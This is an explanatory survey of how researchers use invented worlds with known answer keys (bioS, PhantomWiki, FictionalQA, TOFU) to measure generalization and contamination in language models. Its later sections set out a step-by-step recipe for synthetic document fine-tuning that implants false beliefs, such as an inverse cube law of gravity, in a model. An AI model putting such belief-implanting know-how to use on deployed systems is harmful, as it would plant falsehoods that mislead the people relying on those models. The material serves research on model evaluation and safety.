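# Using fictional universes with known ground truth to measure generalization in language models

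## Why researchers train language models on invented worlds

Researchers use fictional universes to measure generalization, which is what a language model can do beyond repeating what it has read. A fictional universe is a set of made-up people, places, events and rules that an experimenter describes in text and gives to a model to learn or read. The text may be a few hundred sentences about invented film directors and composers, or a whole library on the trading customs of an invented country. The experimenter then asks questions whose answers the text does not state. Because the experimenter made the world, the complete set of correct answers, called the ground truth, is available for marking the model's replies.

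Researchers train language models on invented worlds because it is hard to tell how a model trained on real text arrived at a correct answer. A language model is a program that predicts text, based on the enormous body of text its developers trained it on. When it gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace correctly, it may have extracted the fact from a biography, or its training text may have included the same question and answer on a quiz page. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) designed their experiments in *Physics of Language Models* around this uncertainty. They explained that deleting the question and retraining the model would not resolve it, because the text could still contain the question in French or in broken grammar, or a similar question, such as where Lincoln grew up.

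### The contamination problem

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training text. People outside the company that built the model mostly cannot check for it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades 13 AI developers on what they disclose. Their mean score was 41 out of 100, down 17 points in a year, and training data was among the areas where they scored poorly. Access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is not much help. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their models' weights but scored 26 and 32.

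OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems paired with the repairs that human programmers made. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The company used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for certain tasks each could reproduce the human repair or the exact wording of the problem. Google's model needed only a task's identification number. Reviewers also found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems that an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

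Even researchers with full access to the training text can struggle to tell whether a model has practiced for a test. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, passages that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They then trained the model on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Accuracy on a related test did not rise, but that test is a weak control because the model scored near guessing on it throughout. So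 a developer can keep every test item out of training and still give the model a good deal of practice for the test.

Researchers use invented worlds so that a model can't answer questions by remembering facts from its earlier training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented a couple called Russ and Hay for this reason in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. If nobody had written about the couple before the experiment, no web page could have supplied Hay's birthplace. The questions still need checking, because a question about a fictional event can give away its own answer. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) asked a strong model each question with and without the fictional document, and their multiple-choice tests use only questions the model could not answer without it.

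### How the invented text reaches the model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast collection of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained each of their models, which were small by commercial standards, on 500 billion tokens of web text. Next came midtraining, a shorter stage that still uses text resembling ordinary documents, for which they used 50 billion tokens. They then trained the models on about two million conversations to teach them to act as assistants. This last step is a kind of fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

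All these stages change the model's weights, but the prompt, the text a user gives the model, does not. The model may also write out its reasoning before it answers, called a chain of thought, which affects what can be inferred from a correct answer. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model with a chain of thought writes down 1989 and then looks for that year's winner. A model that must answer immediately has to combine the two facts internally or have memorized the answer. Evans thinks memorization is unlikely in this case but concedes that researchers often cannot be sure.

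An experimenter can bring in a fictional world at any of these points, and the choice decides what the results can show.

Some researchers train a small model from scratch on the invented world and nothing else, so they know every sentence in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of 100,000 people, with details such as birth date, birth city and university, and trained models with at least 124 million weights on them. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted the same biographies to train a model with 44 million weights. Because these models are trained on no other kind of text, they may store and use facts differently from models trained on web text.

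Other researchers take an existing model and train it further on the invented world. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictitious celebrities, with each fact worded thirty ways. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mixed their fiction into ordinary web text at a rate of 5%, because at 50% or more the models memorized the documents. An existing model already has English, arithmetic and common sense, but its earlier training data is unknown, so only the invented facts are certain to be new to it. Balesni and colleagues warn that a model may find facts from brief, artificial fine-tuning harder to use than facts from pretraining, so a poor score may reflect the fine-tuning procedure.

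Putting the fictional text in the prompt takes fewer resources than training on it, but this tests reading and reasoning and does not measure what a model retains from training. The results can differ greatly. The models that Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned on a fact stated in one direction could not give it in the other, yet a model with the statement in its prompt reverses it easily. Prompt-only tests can also be hard to interpret. *SynthWorlds* (2025) explains that a model that fails in an unfamiliar world may be unable to follow the reasoning, or may only lack the background knowledge it usually relies on. It addresses this by building two parallel collections of documents with the same structure, one with real names and one with invented names, and comparing the scores. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes an intermediate approach that alters real documents so that a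 model has to answer from the text instead of from memory.

### A small world, worked through

Suppose an experimenter invents an island with twenty towns and a few hundred inhabitants. One training document gives Hollin as the birthplace of Tomas Reck, and another mentions that Oda Brill's husband is Tomas Reck. The island's ferry charges 3 coins per mile plus a flat 2 coins, but the documents never state that rule. They only report fares for whole-mile distances from 1 to 10 miles, which range from 5 to 32 coins. Every question below is held-out, meaning that the experimenter deliberately kept it out of training to use as a test.

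| Kind of test | What training contained | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Tomas Reck's birthplace, in other words | In which town did Tomas Reck come into the world? | Hollin |
| Interpolation | Fares for 1 to 10 miles | What is the fare for 6.5 miles? | 21.5 |
| Composition | The marriage and the birthplace, in separate documents | What is the birthplace of Oda Brill's husband? | Hollin |
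| Extrapolation | Fares for 1 to 10 miles | What is the fare for 40 miles? | 122 |

Interpolation is answering a new question about a learned fact or handling a new case within the range that training covered. Composition is combining facts or rules that the model learned separately into an answer that no training document states. Extrapolation is correctly answering questions about cases, facts or concepts outside the range that training covered.

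A score means little without its chance level, the score that guessing would get. If each of the twenty towns is equally common as a birthplace, a guesser is right 5% of the time. If half the islanders come from Hollin, a model that always answers "Hollin" scores 50% without having learned anything about individual islanders. Allen-Zhu and Li found this problem in their biographies, where guessing the most common answer did well on the employer's city because so many of the companies were in New York. Zucchet and colleagues use a finer measure based on the probability p that a model gives to the correct answer. The penalty for each answer is −ln p. If a model has learned only how common each town is, its average penalty cannot be lower than the entropy of the towns, −Σ q ln q, where q is each town's share of birthplaces. For twenty equally common towns, that is ln 20, or about 3.0. A lower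 average penalty means that the model has learned something about particular people.

If most married people on the island were born in the same town as their spouse, a model may answer the composition question correctly by giving Oda's own birthplace, without using the fact that she is married to Tomas. The experimenter therefore has to draw the birthplaces of husbands and wives independently.

A harder problem with the ferry example is that the ten fares fit more than one rule. The experimenter's program sets the fare at 40 miles to 3 × 40 + 2 = 122 coins, so 122 is the correct answer, and a model that has only memorized the ten fares cannot work it out. But the ten fares also fit a rule in which the fare stops rising at 32 coins after ten miles, so an answer of 32 would be consistent with everything the model had read. Stating the rule in the documents would remove the ambiguity, but the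 question would then only require the model to apply a known formula.

Researchers can use the same looseness to study goals. Suppose a clerk on the island hands out the last seat on each crowded ferry, and in every training example the passenger who has waited longest also offers the most money. These examples are ambiguous demonstrations because they fit both a clerk who serves people in turn and a clerk who wants the most money. A conflict test separates the two goals, for instance with a latecomer who offers double. Here the answer key records which choice goes with which goal, without marking either as correct. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a full-size version in which a model picks one of five ships for a trading run. In the ambiguous examples, the most profitable choice is also the one that an invented charter requires.

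### From toy stories to invented societies

The approach is older than today's models. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a set of twenty kinds of question about a simulated world in which characters walk between rooms and carry things. A program ran the simulation, so the correct answers were always known. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, which consists of 20,910 commands such as "jump twice", each with one correct sequence of actions. The work on synthetic biographies and the reversal curse, both from 2023, shifted the focus from skills to which facts a model retains from its training text and in what form. Studies of goals came last. Baines and colleagues credit work by Wang and colleagues in 2025 with showing that training on invented documents can implant knowledge that affects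 behaviour. Tice and colleagues followed in January 2026 with millions of generated documents about AI systems behaving well or badly, and the ship dispatcher study followed in September.

Researchers don't use the terms for generalization consistently. Lake and Baroni describe all their SCAN tests as extrapolation from training, but the tests differ greatly in difficulty. Their best recurrent networks (a type that preceded today's models) got 99.8% right on a random fifth of the commands, and 20.8% on commands that required longer action sequences than any in training. When training included the verb "jump" only by itself and the test required combinations such as "jump twice", the best score was 1.2%. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) applies both "compositional generalization" and "extrapolation" to that last test, while *Jump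 to better conclusions* (2018) disputes that SCAN necessarily tests strong generalization. Allen-Zhu and Li use "out-of-distribution" for questions about people when training included their biographies but no questions about them, which is interpolation by the definitions above.

The labels are therefore a poor guide, and interpreting a result requires knowing exactly what the experimenter held out. Lake and Baroni repeated the "jump" experiment with "turn left", again showing the command only by itself in training, and the best score rose from 1.2% to 90.3%. They think this is probably because the action of turning left also appeared throughout training in the answers to commands like "walk left", whereas the action of jumping appeared nowhere else. FictionalQA offers similar choices within a single corpus. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues hold out every news article, the model has still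 read about the same events in blog posts and encyclopedia entries. When they hold out whole events, the model has read nothing about them, so any improvement in predicting the held-out documents must come from learning the fiction's style, not its facts.

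## Building an invented world and its answer key

An invented world consists of a record of what is true in it and a body of text that describes it. The record may be a table of people, a set of logical facts or the notes behind a story. Researchers train the model on the text and mark its answers against the record, so the answer key is wrong wherever the record and the text disagree. The method of generating the record and the text also affects how closely the text resembles ordinary writing and how well a model could score by guessing.

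### Filling in templates

The simplest generator draws facts from lists and inserts them into ready-made sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li built bioS, their dataset of 100,000 biographies, this way. Their program picks a first, middle and last name from pools of 400, 400 and 1,000 English names, and draws again if someone already has that full name. It then picks a birth date, one of 200 US cities as a birthplace, one of 300 universities, one of 100 majors and one of 263 employers. Birth years run from 1900 to 2099, and days run only to 28 so that every date is valid.

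The program makes these choices independently and with equal odds, so knowing a person's university doesn't help predict their employer. The exception is the city where a person works, which is always where their employer is headquartered. The chance level for that attribute is 13.7%, the share of headquarters in New York. Independent choices also produce some implausible biographies, such as that of a person born in 2098 who works for the insurer Allstate. These don't harm a model trained from scratch, because it has no other knowledge for them to contradict.

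The program then turns each record into six sentences. It picks each sentence at random from about 50 templates for that attribute, so a birth date might follow "was born on" or "came into this world on." A biography has about 73 tokens. In the basic version, each person has one biography, the sentences always come in the same order, and the full name appears only at the start. Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the text without changing any facts. They gave people two or five biographies with newly drawn templates, shuffled the sentences, or replaced every pronoun with the full name. They combined these changes to produce 15 more versions of the same world. The changes largely determined whether a model could later answer questions about the people.

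Allen-Zhu and Li also had the language model Llama write biographies from the same records, to get closer to real prose. Llama sometimes left out an attribute, so their program repeated the request until all six were present. That check didn't catch invented details. For example, Llama gave a woman called Nicole Kevin Pratt a husband and three children who weren't in her record.

### How much a model has to store

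Because the program draws from known lists, we can calculate how much information the world contains. A choice among n equally likely values carries log₂ n bits. A birth date has 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 possible values, so it carries about 16 bits.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
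| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun (he, she or they) | Counted as 2 | 1.00 |
| City of work | Fixed by the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The names also carry information. The pools allow 400 × 400 × 1,000 = 160 million full names, and 100,000 of them belong to people in this world. Learning exactly which names exist narrows the possibilities by a factor of 1,600, which adds log₂ 1,600 ≈ 10.6 bits per person. The total is 58.2 bits per person, or 5.8 million bits for the whole world.

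In a 2024 sequel, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much of this information a model can hold. They trained models with between 1 million and 500 million weights on 10,000 to 10 million biographies. Predicting a stock phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance" is not knowledge about a person, so they counted the penalty, −ln p, only on names and attributes. Let a be the average penalty for a full name and b the average penalty for all of one person's attributes together. A model with P weights that has read about N people then stores

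R = N × [log₂(160,000,000 / eᵃ) + log₂(S / eᵇ)] / P

bits per weight, where S is the number of possible combinations of attributes, so that log₂ S is 47.6. A perfect model makes no errors on attributes, so b is 0. It cannot know which person a biography will be about, so the best it can do is give each of the N names a probability of 1/N, which makes a equal to ln N. With N at 100,000, the expression in brackets comes to the same 58.2 bits per person.

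When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. The number and width of a model's layers made little difference. When each fact appeared 100 times, the peak was about 1 bit per weight. Models learned nearly everything when the world contained at most 1.8 bits per weight.

At 2 bits per weight, a model would need about 2.9 million weights to hold the 100,000 biographies. The safer figure of 1.8 bits raises this to 3.2 million, and a model shown each biography 100 times would need 5.8 million. In their original experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li used a model with 124 million weights, over 20 times the largest of these estimates, and showed it the basic biographies about 540 times. Lack of space is therefore not a plausible reason for that model to fail a question about someone.

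Other measurements of capacity give different constants. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found about 3.6 bits per weight in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), using uniformly random data, which contains no patterns to generalize from. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight from a similar experiment with random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the estimates of 2 and 3.6 into a working range of 2 to 4 bits. With these figures, the smallest sufficient model has between about 1.5 and 7.3 million weights, far fewer than 124 million.

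Unrelated text in the training mix can matter much more than the choice of constant. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of "junk" text for every useful one, with 100 presentations of each useful fact, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. At that rate, about 0.05 bits per weight, the 100,000 biographies would need about 116 million weights. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage limited the drop to a factor of two. With 1,000 presentations and no special token, the drop was only a factor of 1.3.

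### Deriving the answers by rule

The people in bioS have no relationships with each other, which limits the questions a researcher can ask about them. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates a community and an encyclopedia about it. The program first grows family trees by repeatedly picking a person and adding a parent or child, within limits such as a maximum number of children. It then makes each pair of people friends with a fixed probability. It also gives each person a birth date that fits the family tree, one of over 300 jobs, and one of over 600 hobbies.

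Templates turn these facts into short articles of about 160 tokens, with sentences such as "The job of David is a farmer." Gong and colleagues tried having Llama write the articles instead, but found factual errors and kept the templates.

A grammar, meaning a set of rules for expanding phrases, generates the questions. It starts with "Who is R?" and replaces R with "the friend of" or another relation, followed by either a name or another R. One expansion gives "Who is the friend of David?", and three can give "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?" Other rules produce questions about how many relatives someone has, or questions that refer to a person by job or hobby instead of by name.

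For each question, the program also writes a matching query in Prolog, a programming language for logic. Prolog stores the world as a list of facts, such as "David's hobby is birdwatching", and a list of rules. One rule states that Y is the nephew of X if X has a sibling A and A has a son Y. To answer "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?", Prolog finds every birdwatcher, then all their friends, then the friends' siblings, and then the siblings' sons. Prolog returns all of these sons, so Gong and colleagues ask a model for a full list of names and grade it with an F1 score, which falls if the model omits correct names or includes wrong ones.

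The query also gives a measure of difficulty that does not depend on model performance. The articles mention only immediate relatives, so finding a nephew takes two steps and finding a second cousin takes five. Gong and colleagues gave four models from 2024 and early 2025 a prompt containing all the articles about a community of 50 people, and scores fell as the number of steps rose.

Generating a world of 100,000 people, with its articles and questions, takes under six minutes on eight processor cores. Researchers can therefore discard a world after one test and make another. They are very unlikely to generate the same world twice, because even 50 people have 1,225 possible friendships, which allows 2¹²²⁵ different friendship networks before counting differences in families, jobs or hobbies.

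A model can't remember the answers to a new world, but it can still practice on other worlds because the articles and questions keep the same form. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained models to search PhantomWiki worlds and found that the skill carried over to worlds the models had never seen. Gong and colleagues expected their design to resist contamination but left testing this to later work.

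### Fiction written by a language model

PhantomWiki articles don't read like ordinary web pages. A language model can write a convincing news story, but it tends to repeat itself when it has to invent many things. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *TOFU* while creating 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, to test whether a model can be made to forget particular people. In a trial run, they asked GPT-4 for 50 authors without specifying any details. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, with a heavy concentration in 1975, and their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". A model could have appeared to know something about these authors just by guessing 1975. For the final version, Maini and colleagues set each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the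 titles from a dataset of real books.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues took similar precautions with FictionalQA, which GPT-4o wrote in stages. It began with 100 "seed events", each a one-paragraph story idea. For each event, the researchers gave the model a year and some random words, and told it to avoid science fiction themes such as time travel. One event involves an entrepreneur, Lila Sorvino, and her AI-driven ice cream carts. GPT-4o expanded each seed into a fact sheet that listed people, places, dates and events, with reasons for what happened. From each sheet it wrote 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. It then wrote five questions about each document, 7,500 in total. Most of the answers appear as a phrase in the document.

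The shared fact sheet helps the 15 documents about an event agree but does not guarantee that they will. *OrgForge* (2026) describes a simulator for company records that addresses the same problem. One incident may appear in a chat thread, a support ticket, a later review and an invoice, and language models do not reliably keep the facts the same across all four. The simulator therefore relies on an external program to enforce consistency.

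Other collections of fiction are smaller or less like ordinary text. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) has 75 hypothetical news items, compiled by hand, and 375 multiple-choice questions about their consequences, such as the value of a newly defined mathematical operation. *Fictional Knowledge* (Chang and colleagues, 2024) tests models with unfinished sentences instead of questions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that its stories rely heavily on futuristic subjects like interstellar travel.

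### Checking that only the corpus gives the answer

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt each question twice to screen out those that give away their own answers. In the "blind" attempt, the model received only the question and could reply that it did not know. In the "informed" attempt, it also received the document the question was based on. GPT-4o then graded both attempts against the intended answer. A correct blind answer means the question does not test knowledge of the fiction, while a wrong informed answer suggests the question is vague or the answer key is faulty. Kirchenbauer and colleagues discarded exact duplicates and the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly blind, which left 3,036 of the 7,500.

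A question that passes this check can still become easy to guess when its format changes. To make multiple-choice tests, Kirchenbauer and colleagues took the wrong options from the answers to other questions and used a small model to select ones that matched the right answer grammatically, but it often chose badly. One question asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon", and only the first of its options, "Thomas Bright", "tie", "Western and Eastern" and "acoustic engineering and psychological principles", is a person. Other questions had wrong options that were too close to the right answer, such as "shared suffering and humanity" when the correct answer was "shared suffering". A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored about 31% before it was trained on any of the fiction, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

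The names also need checking if the model has already read much of the web. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that generates names from the letter patterns of real ones and removes any that appear in lists of English words. This makes an accidental match with the training data less likely, but it cannot rule one out when the model's developer keeps that data private.

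When a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for the names. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports such a search for the Pythia models, which were trained only on a public text collection called The Pile. The search covered 1,000 names from each category, half real and half invented. Depending on the category, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times and the median invented name between 0 and 2 times, so invented names were rare in the training text but not always absent.

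These checks also go out of date. TOFU has been public since January 2024, so newer models may have been trained on text about its fictional authors. One New News item reports that Donald Trump launched a cryptocurrency. He really did launch one in January 2025, after the release of the Qwen 2.5 models that Park and colleagues tested, but later models may have been trained on news reports of it.

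### What models learned from FictionalQA

Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained existing Llama and Gemma models on their mixture of 5% fiction and 95% web text to find out what the models retain from the fiction. Each training step used 128 passages, about six of them fictional. The researchers tried three ways of holding out part of the fiction. The style split holds out one style of document, the event split holds out a third of the events, and the document split holds out one document in each style for every event. In a separate version, they trained on the fact sheets instead of the documents written from them.

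At first, training on the documents made the models better at predicting held-out documents, slightly more so under the document split than under the event split. The models then began to memorize their training documents and got worse at predicting the held-out ones. Training on the fact sheets produced the smallest gains on the multiple-choice questions, even though the model had memorized most of the sheets it trained on. This is surprising, because a fact sheet states the facts more directly than a blog post does, but it fits the evidence from bioS that varied wording makes facts easier to use.

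However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the fact sheets. Training used only about 66 sheets, compared with roughly 1,000 documents in the event split. Because fiction always made up 5% of the mixture, the model trained on each sheet far more often than on each document. The poor result could come from the list format, the repetition or both, and separating them would require many differently worded sheets about each event.

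The event split produced a more troubling result, because the Llama model with 8 billion weights improved almost as much on questions about held-out events, which it had read nothing about, as on questions about events in the training documents. It gained 12.9 percentage points on the held-out events (from 30.5% to 43.4%) and 13.4 on the training events (from 31.9% to 45.3%), so knowledge of particular events accounts for perhaps half a point. Without the held-out events, the whole improvement would have looked like learned facts.

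Faulty answer options explain part of the improvement. The option "Western and Eastern" appeared in nearly a third of the questions, and the untrained model often chose it. Rejecting it accounts for 26% of the newly correct answers about training events and 30% of those about held-out events. Most of the improvement remains unexplained. Kirchenbauer and colleagues looked for names and words that the two groups of events shared, but this overlap did not explain which questions the model improved on. A model trained only on web text did not improve, so the fiction had an effect. The researchers concluded that the models had mainly learned general features of the fiction, such as its style and the kind of answer that fits it.

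Models may still be able to learn facts from such documents. Training was short, with fewer than five passes through the fiction, and some knowledge may have gone undetected because some questions had two acceptable answers. Kirchenbauer and colleagues have since released a second set of multiple-choice questions, with wrong options written for each question and four blind and four informed attempts at each. Their published experiments use the original set.

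### Control, realism and guessing

| | bioS | PhantomWiki | FictionalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the answers come from | Random draws from fixed lists | Logical queries over facts and rules | A language model's questions about its own documents |
| Likely faults in the answer key | Programming errors | Programming errors or a badly written rule | Vague questions, conflicting documents, several acceptable answers |
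| Style of the text | Six stock sentences per person | Short stock articles about related people | Five kinds of document found on the web |
| What helps a guesser | Common values, such as New York | Surnames shared within families | Recurring themes and poorly chosen options |

The largest practical difference is how precisely a researcher can interpret a score. In bioS, the probability of every answer is known in advance, so Allen-Zhu and Li could measure knowledge in bits. FictionalQA doesn't allow an equivalent calculation because nobody knows how likely GPT-4o was to invent the name Lila Sorvino. Researchers have to estimate the chance level through experiments, such as blind attempts and questions about events the model has not read about.

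Even with an exact answer key, a model can reach the right answers in a way the researcher did not intend. When Kabra and colleagues added conditions on personal attributes to their PhantomWiki questions, some attributes were so rare that searching for the question's wording brought up the right article. The models learned to do that and stopped breaking questions into steps. The answer key was still correct, so the scores alone did not reveal the shortcut.

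Some newer designs keep the facts in a table and use a language model only for the writing. *ContinuousBench* (2026) describes a world of invented creatures called Geminon, whose attributes come from a fixed index. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the index into encyclopedia entries, trainers' field notes, accounts of how creatures evolve and comparisons between them. The larger version has over 1.4 million articles. The model also had to list the attributes mentioned in each article, so researchers can estimate how often each fact occurs in the training text. The count is approximate because it depends on the model's own lists, and the program discards any listed attribute it cannot match to the index.

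## Teaching the world to a model and checking that it was learned

A model may get a question about an invented world wrong because it can't generalize, or because it never learned the facts behind the answer. Suppose a model trained on the island documents can't name the birthplace of Oda Brill's husband. We can't conclude anything about composition until we know that the model can name Tomas Reck as Oda's husband and, separately, name Tomas's birthplace. Researchers therefore need to test the training facts first. When to run that test and what it must cover depend on how facts get into a model.

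### How a small model learns biographies

Zucchet and colleagues tracked learning from the first training step in models trained only on synthetic biographies. To measure knowledge of facts rather than memory of sentences, they divided the sentence templates between training and test separately for each person. For example, the training text might say that one person "is a native of" Shanghai, while that wording appears for another person only in the test. They measured the average penalty, −ln p, on the words that state each attribute throughout training.

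The penalty fell quickly at first, as the model learned which cities, universities and employers are common. It then levelled off at the entropy of the values, the lowest penalty a model can reach without learning about individuals. The model began to connect people with their own attributes only after this plateau, and the penalty fell again.

The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the world. One statistical explanation is that a model has to read several biographies of the same person before it has any evidence that the attributes belong to that person, and those biographies are further apart in a larger world. Zucchet and colleagues also found a mechanical cause in attention, the part of a model that draws information from earlier words. To predict someone's birthplace, the model has to draw on the name. The researchers saved one model's attention patterns at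 different stages of training and imposed them on a new model learning from scratch. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the first model's plateau. Patterns from the first thousand steps made it learn more slowly than untrained ones did, probably because early attention goes to words like "native of" instead of to the name.

A model whose training stops on the plateau can therefore complete a biography with a plausible city and still know almost nothing about the person described. It would fail every generalization test because it hadn't learned the facts, whether or not it could generalize from them. Using a larger model may not fix this, because the length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size.

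The plateau is shorter when some people appear in the training data more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues ranked the people and made the person at rank r appear in proportion to 1/r^α, so everyone appears equally often when α is 0 and the distribution becomes more uneven as α rises. In runs of 16,000 steps, the plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population. At 0.7, the top person appears about 126 times as often as the person ranked 1,000th. The likely reason is that the model develops attention patterns by reading repeatedly about a few people, and these patterns then work for everyone.

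The drawback appears after the plateau, when the model is slowest to learn about the people it rarely reads about. Training on a subset of people first and then on everyone equally worked better than any fixed mix. If an invented world has a few celebrities and many minor characters, as the real web does, researchers should check recall for the minor characters separately, because a good average can hide poor recall of them.

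Adding people later can also make the model forget the earlier ones. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on new individuals, its performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Performance fell further when there were more new people. Mixing the old biographies back in helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns barely changed, and a toy network with no attention behaved similarly, so the new associations were probably overwriting old ones in the layers that store facts. If an experimenter teaches the island's birthplaces in one round and its marriages in the next, the model may fail a question about where Oda's husband was born only because the second round erased the birthplaces.

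### Writing a library about one claim

Models that have already read much of the web usually learn an invented world through synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a version based on Wang and colleagues' work. A more recent recipe comes from Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* It goes roughly as follows:

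1. A language model expands the claim into a "universe context", five to eight paragraphs that treat it as uncontroversial, and lists six to ten key facts.
2. The model proposes 18 types of document, such as news articles and textbook passages. Each can come in six registers, three lengths and four stances towards the claim, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing. That allows 1,296 combinations.
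3. Another model writes the documents. An editing pass removes placeholders, hedging and any allusion to the true fact.
4. The researchers train the target model to predict the documents, as in pretraining.
5. They test whether the model now answers and acts as though the claim were true.

The universe context keeps the documents from contradicting each other about what follows from a false claim. For example, one of Slocum and colleagues' false claims is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so the context has to specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

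For each claim, Slocum and colleagues trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens in all. Generating the documents cost about $80. In smaller runs, models typically began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more.

The researchers then rewrote the documents to find out which features mattered. Agreement with the universe context and clear statements of the claim made a large difference, while realism and the apparent credibility of the people quoted made little. Variety also mattered. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but reduced the number of different instructions used to generate them, until every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. The models still did about as well on direct questions, but they were much worse at using the claim in other reasoning.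 Checking recall with direct questions is therefore necessary but not enough, because models trained on two different corpora can answer those questions equally well and still be very differently prepared for a generalization test.

The model writing the text tends to repeat itself, as with TOFU's fictitious authors. Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that they found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in the synthetic documents they generated at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They began giving the generator random names and a list of things to avoid.

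A model trained only on documents about one claim tends to bring it up in unrelated conversations. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in an equal number of web documents and putting a short tag before each synthetic one, so that the model learned to associate the material with the tag. Højmark and Scheurer had the opposite problem, with models that could state a fact when asked but ignored it in tasks where it mattered, so they dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web text. Placing the test's own prompts in front of the training documents helped most, although some models then lost much of their ability to act as assistants. This method may suit a researcher who needs a model to act on a fact, but it is unsuitable for measuring generalization because the training text then contains the situation that was supposed to be new.

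### Format and kind of fact

Fine-tuning a model on documents is not always an effective way to teach it facts. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports events in 2024, which took place after the model's training data ended. After 40 passes through the articles, the model correctly answered 11% of exam questions about them. The same kind of fine-tuning taught models to write in ten tones so well that a grader matched 96.3% of replies to the right tone.

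These tasks differ in several ways at once, so Zhao and colleagues ran nearly 4,000 further experiments that varied the number of facts, their type, the format of the training text and the form of the test. Question-and-answer pairs were among the most effective training formats, and Wikipedia-style articles were among the least effective. Numbers were much harder to teach than categories, such as a person's specialty. Facts that appeared only as a step in a longer argument were also hard to recover. Results did not differ significantly between facts about the real world and facts about a persona for the model to adopt, such as a park ranger.

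Articles probably did worse than synthetic documents because the model was given much less text. Zhao and colleagues used datasets of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens to teach up to 4,000 facts, while Slocum and colleagues used 20 million tokens for a single claim and its background. Articles can probably work, but inefficiently. Question-and-answer pairs need less text, but they also give the model practice in the format of the test. Each type of fact also needs its own recall check, because a model that fails to work out a new ferry fare may simply have retained the old fares less well than people's occupations.

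### How deeply a model holds a fact

Researchers in this field say that a model believes a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true. Slocum and colleagues measure the depth of a belief by its generality, robustness and internal representation. They implanted 24 false claims and compared synthetic documents with two methods that need less compute. One was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 written by another model. The other was AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights that link a subject to an attribute.

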